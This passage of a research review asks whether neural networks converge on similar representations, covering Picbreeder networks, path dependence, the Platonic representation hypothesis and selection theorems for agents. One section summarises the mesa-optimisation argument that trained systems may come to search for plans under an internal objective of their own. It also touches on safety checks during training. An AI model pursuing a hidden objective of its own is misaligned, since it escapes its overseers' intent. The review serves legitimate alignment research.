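A more striking comparison matches the outputs almost exactly. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network draws each picture by taking the position of each dot and returning its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw skulls that look the same. The first came from Picbreeder. The second had the same layout but started with new random weights, and was trained by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture.

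The networks have little in common internally. When each neuron's activity is drawn as a picture, the bred network's pictures are symmetrical from the early layers onwards. The copy combines the two halves of the skull only in its last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal state a *fractured entangled representation*, because it splits one idea, such as symmetry, into separate pieces and mixes up things that ought to be independent.

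The copy still looked disorderly when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. This makes it less likely that the copy contains orderly features in a rotated form that single neurons don't reveal. A harder objection to answer is that the comparison changes more than the optimiser. The bred network had no fixed target, its wiring grew along with its weights, and people chose the parents in every generation. Any of these could have produced the order. For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer only hints from behaviour. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three tries but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time.

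Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that the wiring matters. When they kept the bred network's special wiring, reset the other weights and trained them by gradient descent, some of the symmetry came back. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which in one case reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left more orderly features. This worked best at a particular number of layers for each picture, and three standard ways of cutting networks down to the same size failed. A newer optimiser, Muon, gave more orderly networks than Adam, but it also reached a lower loss, which may explain its advantage.

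Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks if the loss rewards order. Sheppard and colleagues used their organizer on a butterfly from Picbreeder and got a nearly identical picture with much more regular internal patterns.

Two networks with the same loss can produce identical pictures, but hidden differences between them affect what happens when training continues. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives a simple example. The function y = |x| has the shape of a V. One network can produce it with a single weight that controls the slope of both arms, and another can fit each arm separately. If both are then trained on only the right arm of a slightly steeper V, the first network steepens the left arm as well, while the second may distort it. Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the skull study, repeatedly trained networks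 towards a variation and back again, using only part of the inputs, and measured the damage to the output on the rest. The orderly networks forgot much less, provided the variation suited their structure and the changes were not too large.

### Path dependence

If training can replace one solution with another, what someone finds in a network may depend on when they inspect it. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) divide path dependence (how much the details of training affect the result) into eight aspects that could in principle vary separately.

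Three strands concern differences between runs: how much the results vary with the seed, how much they vary with small changes to the setup, and whether they fall into a few distinct types or spread out evenly. Four concern the course of one run: whether a network stays in the type it first falls into, whether its state halfway through predicts its final state, whether the effects of early interventions last, and whether early circuits survive. The last strand is whether the result can be predicted from a fixed rule, such as "training ends with the smallest circuit", without following training step by step.

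The two extremes have different practical consequences:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A safety check halfway through training | Probably still holds at the end | Late changes may make it worthless |
| An early correction | Can shape the final model | Later training tends to erase it |
| Two laboratories with almost the same method | May get models that behave differently | Should get similar models |

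Both extremes have drawbacks. Checks during training are most useful when early properties persist, but then a safe result at one laboratory is weaker evidence about a slightly different model at another. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the strands go together but don't claim to have shown it. They also leave open whether being predictable over time actually conflicts with being predictable from run to run.

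Grokking is close to the low extreme. Most seeds eventually lead to the same kind of solution. A test of the modular division network at step 50,000 would have found that it could only memorise, yet the final network could solve nearly every problem. Examining the network's internals might have given more warning, since Sheppard and colleagues found faint versions of the final regular patterns well before its answers improved.

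The evidence from language models is mixed. In Chang and colleagues' small models, repeating the pretraining on the same data changed some safety failures but changed the overall pattern little. Hu and colleagues cite work by Sellam and others in which a measure of gender bias varied widely between training runs. One reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post guessed that the loss depends little on the path training takes, while particular behaviours and representations depend on it moderately or strongly. Another expected path dependence to matter most for safety in systems whose behaviour influences their own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. Early behaviour can then determine which situations the system learns from later.

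### Rare outcomes

In the same discussion, a reader offered to bet that most current designs have practically no path dependence, because repeated runs give such similar results. Another disagreed, and described a small network that learned to separate two groups of points. When training included a penalty on the weights for only the first 100 steps or so, the network learned a different boundary than it did with ordinary training, and that boundary was still there at least 5,000 steps later.

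Repeated runs could not have revealed this. If only one random start in 10^15 leads to some unusual solution, nobody would find it by changing the seed, but a short, deliberate change early in training might lead there every time. The first reader accepted this and said the disagreement was about the term "path dependent", which they would not use if the path makes no difference across ordinary random starts. The distinction matters for safety because agreement between seeds shows what happens when nobody interferes with training, and an attacker or a careless change of method would interfere.

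Outcomes that are merely uncommon are also easy to miss. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them under the same conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster. After more than 30,000 generations, one of them also began to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the beginning. If each population had a one in twelve chance of doing this, about 65% of experiments with five populations would not have produced it.

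Lenski's team had frozen samples as the experiment ran, so they could restart that population from different points in its past. The ability evolved again only from the later samples, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve. Researchers can do the same with a neural network by saving copies during training and continuing from each with new seeds. If copies from before some point lead to varied results and copies from after it all lead to the same one, the solution became fixed at about that point.

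## Are large models converging on the same representations?

Training a large language model dozens of times with different seeds would cost too much, so researchers compare existing large models. These differ in design, data and purpose as well as seed. If their internal representations still match, something they have in common must explain it.

*Model stitching* directly tests whether two networks' representations match. Researchers cut both networks in the middle and join the front half of network A to the back half of network B through a small adapter. They train only the adapter, which can only take weighted sums of the front half's outputs and add constants. If the combined network still performs well, the back half of B can use A's representation. This test is close to Yamins and Nayebi's weak match, but it covers only the information that B needs.

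*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that different networks learn similar representations. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined part of a network trained to recognise objects to part of one trained to recognise places, and the combination worked well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. In 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that networks trained without labels could also be joined to networks trained on labelled images. They described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way. The name refers to the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

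### Counting shared neighbours

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, holds that successful networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to the training data.

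To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. The vision model receives only the pictures and the language model only the captions. For each item, one finds the *k* items that each model represents most similarly, and counts how many the two models share. Here is an invented example with four items and k = 1:

| Item | Nearest for the vision model | Nearest for the language model | Shared? |
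|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Husky in snow | Husky in snow | Yes |
| Husky in snow | Wolf in snow | Poodle on a sofa | No |
| Poodle on a sofa | Cat on a sofa | Husky in snow | No |
| Cat on a sofa | Poodle on a sofa | Poodle on a sofa | Yes |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items, so the chance score here is 1/3. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are.

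Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. They also counted how many of 19 image tasks each model solved, treating a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. Models that solved many tasks shared more neighbours with one another than models that solved few did. But 49 of the 78 were small networks of one design, each trained on a different set of images, some of them synthetic, and 17 were vision transformers. If most of the weak models were among the small networks, differences in training data may explain why their representations varied.

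Huh and colleagues compared text and image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and kept the best score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and better vision models shared more with the language models. However, the score reached only 0.16, which means that the models shared between one and two of every ten neighbours. By chance, they would share about 0.1 of every ten. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity with major differences left to explain. They also report that they chose to count neighbours after a more global measure showed only a very weak trend.

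### Why would models converge?

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is that models now learn more tasks at once, so fewer representations suit every task. This is the contravariance principle again, and it supports the claim that the environment rules out the alternatives, although the few solutions that remain could still differ.

Greater capacity is another possible cause of convergence. If a single representation is best, small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations, while large networks can get close to it. This explanation supports the claim that training reaches a good solution. But a large network can also express more alternatives, so capacity alone might make models less alike.

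For this reason Huh and colleagues also propose that deep networks have a bias towards simple solutions, which grows stronger as the networks get bigger. If this bias is the main cause of the models' agreement, the agreement doesn't show that the data allowed only one solution. The experiments show that similarity rises with competence, but they don't separate the three causes.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about what the shared representation would be. They imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A *contrastive learner* trains by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under some further assumptions, the similarity that it learns to assign to a pair is, apart from a constant,

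similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose that a and b each have a probability of 10% and occur together with a probability of 5%. The ratio of their joint probability to the product of their individual probabilities is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and their similarity is the natural logarithm of this, about 1.6. If they occurred together only by chance, the ratio would be 1 and the similarity 0. Since each event has one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences, so a learner trained on either arrives at the same similarities. Colour comes close to this in practice. Huh and colleagues calculated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and compared the result with the similarities in language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

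Huh and colleagues accept that the information two models' inputs share limits how alike the models can become. Most sentences do not correspond to exactly one picture. For example, no description conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also note that robotics has not shown the same convergence, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts. Developers also tend to aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware, which could make models similar even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

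### Correcting for chance

Some similarity measures give unrelated representations scores well above zero, and give larger models higher scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the width and depth of the models.

Wider models can score higher by chance on measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how similar each model makes every pair of inputs, and the score expected by chance rises with the number of values in each representation divided by the number of inputs. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

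Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and calculating the best score over all layers again. They repeated this many times and took as a threshold the level that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. Then

calibrated score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below the threshold counted as zero. Suppose that two small models score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and two large ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

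Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for shared neighbours it stayed at about 0.85. The models did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. The team concludes that models converge on which inputs are close to which, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

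However, the correction may remove too much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers with the best real score. Suppose the best real score is 0.60, in layers where chance gives 0.20, but chance gives 0.55 in some other layers. The best layers would score 0.50 if calibrated against their own chance level, but they score only 0.11 when calibrated against 0.55.

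Shi and colleagues measured how CKA with vision models changes with size in four families of language models. A value of 1 means that the score always rises with size, and −1 that it always falls:

| Family | Raw trend | Trend after calibrating the best score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family when they used only the middle layer or only the last layer. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Their explanation is incomplete, because the LLaMA-1 trend unexpectedly also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers separately before choosing the best. The OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 trends each rest on only three model sizes.

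They also found that how the representations are prepared can decide whether models seem to converge, including when similarity is measured by shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing representations. With clipping, the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layer was 0.84 for shared neighbours and 0.70 for CKA. With a simpler standard preparation that leaves out the clipping, the trends became −0.92 and −1.00.

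### How close is a near neighbour?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger collections. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture may be only loosely related to it, and two models may both choose it because nothing else is closer. When there are many cars to choose from, a vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle while a language model picks a caption that names the same make, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

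With 1,024 items and k = 10, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135. With 15 million items, they scored 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a large collection does not eliminate agreement in general. When k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items, the vision-language score stayed stable. The vision and language models therefore group items in roughly the same way but differ on which items are the closest matches.

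Shi and colleagues got a similar result but interpret it differently. They think the score falls at least partly because the test has changed, since the ten nearest items are the closest 1% of a set of 1,024 but the closest one in 1.5 million of a set of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues would accept this description, but they argue that two identical representations would agree at every scale, so the fall is still evidence against full convergence.

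Huh and colleagues found that longer captions made language models more similar to vision models, but when Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. On CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad patterns, agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of the level that two vision models reach with each other. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, agreement was only 51–58% of that level. Among pictures of a single category, where only details differ, agreement on the ranking was higher, at 77–85% of the level for two vision models. This fits badly with the idea that the models differ mainly in fine detail.

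Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models and the original set of 1,024 items. It had continued in part when they measured capability by how well a model predicts text or completes everyday descriptions. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge instead, recent language models were no more similar to vision models than earlier strong ones had been. They used the same vision models throughout, so improving both kinds of model together might give a different result.

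A third paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), asks whether the decisive difference is between near and far at all. It separates which inputs a model connects from how far apart the model places them. To test for connections on a large scale, the researchers linked all the inputs for each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links two models shared. After calibration, this score grew with model size, just as the count of near neighbours did.

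The next test also required the links to have similar lengths in both models. On a moderate setting, a shared link whose length differed by 10% counted as only 0.39 of a link, and total scores fell to 35–39% of their original level. A stricter requirement must lower the score, but the scores also rose less steeply with model size, so the models were not converging much on distances.

Shi and colleagues dispute that the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network connecting all the data points, measures large-scale structure. The tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but the team could not establish that the match grew with model size.

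*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why neighbours match better than distances across models. It treats each representation as a weighted sum of a few attributes, such as "animal", "dog-like" and "snow". Two inputs are similar if they share many attributes. Different models may give "snow" different weights, which changes the distances, but a husky and a wolf in the snow share so many attributes that they stay close under most weightings. Bangachev et al. tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a representation as a small number of active features. These features were often more alike between image and text models than the original representations were.

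### Do similar representations lead to similar reasoning?

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Surprisingly, training made the models less alike. The average CKA between pairs of models fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training.

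These are raw scores, and chance probably inflated both, since the representations are wide and there were only 800 inputs. But the measure of shared neighbours also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435, and chance would give less than 0.01 on that measure. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity of the untrained models to the design that all transformers share. These results don't contradict the trend Huh and colleagues reported, because training could push all models apart from a similar start and still leave the most capable ones closer together than the rest.

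The models' representations were also more similar in earlier layers than in later ones. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple test on its internal activity could first predict whether its answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a question in similar ways but reason about it differently. However, the late layers also prepare the output in each model's own vocabulary, which could lower the similarity even if the reasoning were the same.

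Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved, the opposite of what we would expect on the Anna Karenina scenario. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while questions of science or common sense can be answered in several ways. This is what the contravariance principle would predict, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it on other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

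The models share only slight information about whether their answers are correct. A test trained on one model's activity to predict whether that model was right could do the same for another model with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the shared information from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the problems used.

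### Models that predict a changing scene

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. World models should be a favourable case for convergence, because the scene follows the same rules whichever network predicts it. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models in five simulated environments, including a maze and a task with a rope. In each model, a fixed vision network turned the image into numbers, and a transformer learned to predict the next set of numbers. The transformer always had the same design, but the vision networks differed. Some were vision transformers trained in three different ways, and one was a ResNet, an older convolutional design.

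The team measured similarity by counting the neighbours that each predictor shared with a reference predictor, which used one of the vision transformers. Predictors that used the other vision transformers mostly grew more like the reference during training, while the one that used the ResNet stayed different. Similarity usually dropped at the start of training, when the predictors began to transform their inputs, and then often recovered, so it was not simply inherited from the vision networks. Stitching gave further evidence of similarity, since for several pairs of good models a small adapter between the two predictors preserved most of their ability to plan.

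Performance alone does not explain how similar each version's representation is to the reference's, and the design of the vision network probably matters. The ResNet version, whose representation was different, was also the worst at most of the tasks. But in the maze task it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three versions built on larger relatives of the reference's vision network, which succeeded 72% to 74% of the time and were much more similar to the reference.

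### World, data or architecture?

The best evidence that models' representations are becoming more similar is that models increasingly place the same inputs near one another, at a coarse scale. This result depends on how researchers prepare the representations, and the increase may be levelling off. The evidence that the distances between inputs or their overall arrangement are becoming more similar is weak or disputed.

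Shared architecture explains much of the similarity among language models, as the untrained models show, but it can hardly explain the similarity between language models and vision models. An untrained language model has no way to connect the word "husky" with a picture of one, so if a trained language model's neighbours match those of a vision model far more often than chance, the language model must have learned something.

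Training methods matter as well. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size agreed closely on distances or neighbours. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. The task had many equally good solutions, and the penalty selected among them. Image classifiers were less sensitive to the penalty. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without it, contrary to the team's prediction.

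How much comes from shared data is harder to establish. Shi and colleagues measured how fast the count of shared neighbours falls as the collection of images and captions grows. From the rates they report, each doubling has the following effect:

| Pair of models | What the two models share | Fall in score per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one language model with different seeds | Data, design and training method | about 1% |
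| Two vision models | Kind of input | about 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | Subject matter | about 33% |
| Unrelated representations | Nothing | 50% |

Models that have more in common agree in finer detail. This is consistent with data and design playing an important role, but several things change from row to row, so the pattern doesn't show how much either one matters.

Bangachev and colleagues compared large language models with models built to represent short texts, and found that the two kinds agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The results suggest that the error in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word four times as common has half the error. If so, more data would make models more alike by reducing noise. Usama and Chang also cite 2025 work by Zeyu Li and others as evidence that overlap between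 datasets and tasks makes models similar.

Similarity between the representations of a language model and a vision model trained only on images is the best candidate for an effect of the world itself, because the two models share no training examples. But people choose what to write about and photograph, and they often choose the same things. If wedding cakes appear near brides in both text and pictures, two models can agree about cakes and brides without having learned how often people eat cake. Models also share mistakes, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

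Landau and Keren (2026) make a related objection from the philosophy of mind in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents "dog" and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right. Finding the same state in a second system doesn't determine this either. They think one would have to show what the rest of the system uses the state for. Until then, the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

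None of these experiments varies the world and the data independently, but a simulation could. Suppose wolves in a simulated world live mostly in forests, but its photographers and writers record them mostly in snow. If a vision model and a language model trained on these records both placed wolves close to snow, they would have converged on how wolves were recorded rather than on where wolves live.

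## What must a capable agent learn from a rich environment?

An *agent*, a system that chooses actions to reach goals, will fail at some tasks if it is wrong about where wolves live. If it believes they live in snow when they live in forests, it will search the snow and find none. Success at enough tasks therefore shows that the agent has learned something about the world itself, whereas two models can agree about wolves and both be wrong. A *selection theorem*, a name John Wentworth proposed in 2021, makes the inference from success exact by deriving what a system must contain from how well it performs.

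These theorems measure performance by *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance on a task. They assume that the agent has low regret on a wide range of tasks and show what it must have learned. They don't establish whether training will produce such an agent.

### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a doctor choosing a diagnosis. The environment consists of variables that affect one another, such as diseases and symptoms. The decision's payoff depends on these variables, but the decision doesn't change them.

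The environment is rich if the agent must cope with a large family of changes to it. Each change fixes a variable or alters it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, and random mixtures of these changes also count. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain, and its regret must never exceed a limit δ. If δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine a complete causal model of every variable that influences the payoff, except in finely balanced environments that would almost never arise by chance.

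The proof works by finding the mixture of changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent wins a point for guessing correctly whether a lawn is wet, and we want to find the probability p that the lawn is wet when the sprinkler is on. We tell the agent that someone has turned the sprinkler on with probability q, and has otherwise dried the lawn. The lawn is then wet with probability q × p, so an agent with no regret guesses "wet" if q × p is above ½ and "dry" if it is below. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with the sprinkler forced off gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the sprinkler affects the lawn.

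If we allow some regret, the agent can switch early or late. With a regret of up to 0.1, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that, when regret is small, the error in the causal model grows in proportion to it. This error may make weak causal links impossible to detect.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Records of diseases and symptoms may show that the two occur together but not which causes the other. In that case, no training method can guarantee an agent that adapts to all these changes unless the method adds correct assumptions from elsewhere, because the agent would need information that the data don't contain.

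### Reaching goals with many steps

Most agents do change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for such agents in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

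Here the environment is rich if it sets many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps, including goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. The performance condition is that on every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate the probability P of each transition between states, with

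error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. We ask the robot to push ten times, and before it starts, it must choose one of two targets: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. If r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. If r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A robot that always makes the better choice therefore switches targets when r goes from 6 to 7, which shows that the door's chance of opening is near 70%. More pushes would give a finer estimate.

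For a transition with a probability of ½, the bound gives these figures:

| Longest goals, n | Allowed shortfall, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 steps | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 steps | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 51 steps | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 501 steps | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because always guessing ½ would never give an error above 0.5. The last row shows that an agent with only half the best possible success rate must still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

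Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the limit on the error for a perfect agent with 51-step goals is 0.02, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within the limit.

The guarantee does not hold if every goal concerns only the next step. The agent then needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

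They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's performance condition did not hold. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The researchers suggest extracting models this way to check the plans of capable agents.

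Here, "contains a world model" means only that the agent's choices carry enough information for someone to reconstruct the model. The theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan.

### Betting on what will happen next

Real agents seldom see everything that matters, and few do well on every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that make random choices and to environments they can only partly observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows both, and requires low regret only on average.

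Nayebi's agent has a memory of what it has observed and bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given outcome. The tests are rich if many of these bets have a clearly better side, and if that side is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". If the better side were always the same, an agent could do well by always giving that answer.

The proof rests on one equation. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent chooses the worse side with probability w. Then

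regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better side wins 75% of the time, m is 0.25 and regret is two-thirds of w. An agent with 5% regret on such bets can choose the worse side at most 7.5% of the time. If the better side wins only 51% of the time, an agent that always chooses the worse side has only 4% regret. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned distinctions that hardly affect its score.

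The same equation shows what an agent must remember. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that opens 75% of the time when pushed, or 25% of the time if someone has used its faulty lock. The door looks the same either way. If the robot's memory is also the same, it has to bet the same way in both cases, and its regret averages at least one-third. A robot with lower regret must remember whether someone used the lock. But if only one test in ten depends on the lock, forgetting whether it was used adds only about 3% to the average regret, so a robot with 5% average regret might have forgotten.

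The guarantee is also weaker when an agent's regret is low only on average. Nayebi proves a version of Richens and colleagues' result for this case in fully visible environments. Its bound on the error never falls below the average regret, however long the goals are, because an agent with low average regret can still fail completely at a few goals.

Simple bets also show only which side is better, so an agent could make the same bets in a world where an outcome has a 60% chance and in one where it has a 90% chance. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies the odds. With K different lotteries, the average squared error in the recovered probability is at most 2 × average regret + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of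 about 0.15.

### When must two agents have equivalent memories?

Nayebi also proves that, under three conditions, two agents' memories must be translatable into each other:

- On the same set of tests, both agents' regret approaches zero.
- Whenever two histories call for different confident bets, some of the tests expose the difference.
- Each memory is *minimal*, which means that it treats two histories differently only if some test calls for different confident bets.

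An agent with low regret must separate histories that need different bets, and if its memory is minimal, it separates no others. Two such agents must therefore sort histories into the same groups, and can differ only in how they label them. One robot might record a used lock as 1 and the other as 0, but each state of one memory would still correspond to exactly one state of the other.

This is an exact form of the argument that training determines the solution. The tests correspond to a rich environment, and the vanishing regret corresponds to an optimiser that reaches a good solution. Minimality is an extra condition that neither guarantees. A robot that also remembered the door's colour would do just as well on the tests, so something else, such as an inductive bias towards simple solutions, would have to make it forget the colour.

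The dictionary could also be very complicated, but Yamins and Nayebi show that it is linear for common kinds of network if the further assumptions of their theorems hold. Neither result covers distinctions that no test depends on.

### Do varied environments favour systems that search?

An agent can contain information about its environment without planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an older and less rigorous argument that varied environments favour systems that do plan. It calls a trained system a *mesa-optimiser* if the system searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. In a maze, for example, such a system would work out a path instead of following memorised turns. The argument for planning does not settle what the system's objective would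 be.

Their toy formula measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different strategy. It costs f(x) bits of training to build a system that can do x bits of search on the spot. Training divides the remaining bits among the N situations, so each situation gets

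(P − f(x)) / N + x

The formula does not divide x by N, because the system can devote its whole search to the situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training selects the x that makes this total largest. With invented values of P = 100 and f(x) = x², the results are:

| Situations, N | Total without search | Best amount of search, x | Total with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 |
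| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Search makes almost no difference with one situation, but with 100 it increases the total tenfold.

Hubinger and colleagues say the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. N is vague because there are several ways to divide an environment into situations. The amount of training needed to build a search procedure probably depends somewhat on the environment, though the formula treats it as independent of N. The computing power available to the finished system also limits x. Real situations also usually have something in common, and if a few stored rules work in most of them, dividing the training by N exaggerates the advantage of search.

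Even if search would score best, the optimiser may not find it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it improves performance. They also expect a penalty on running time to favour stored rules over search. However, Richens and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 that reports signs of planning in agents that were not designed to plan.

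### Good directions from an incoherent map

Some models predict well yet seem to lack a coherent model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, without a map. Nearly 100% of the turns the transformers predicted were legal, and the transformers usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours, the transformers' route planning broke down.

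Making legal moves is weak evidence that a program has a good model of the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

The team therefore proposed two stricter tests. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, it should recognise the continuations that are possible from only one of them. A model trained on synthetic games of the board game Othello recovered the true rules according to these tests, but one trained on championship games did not. A plausible reason is that experts avoid most legal moves, so their games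 are a less rich environment for learning the rules.

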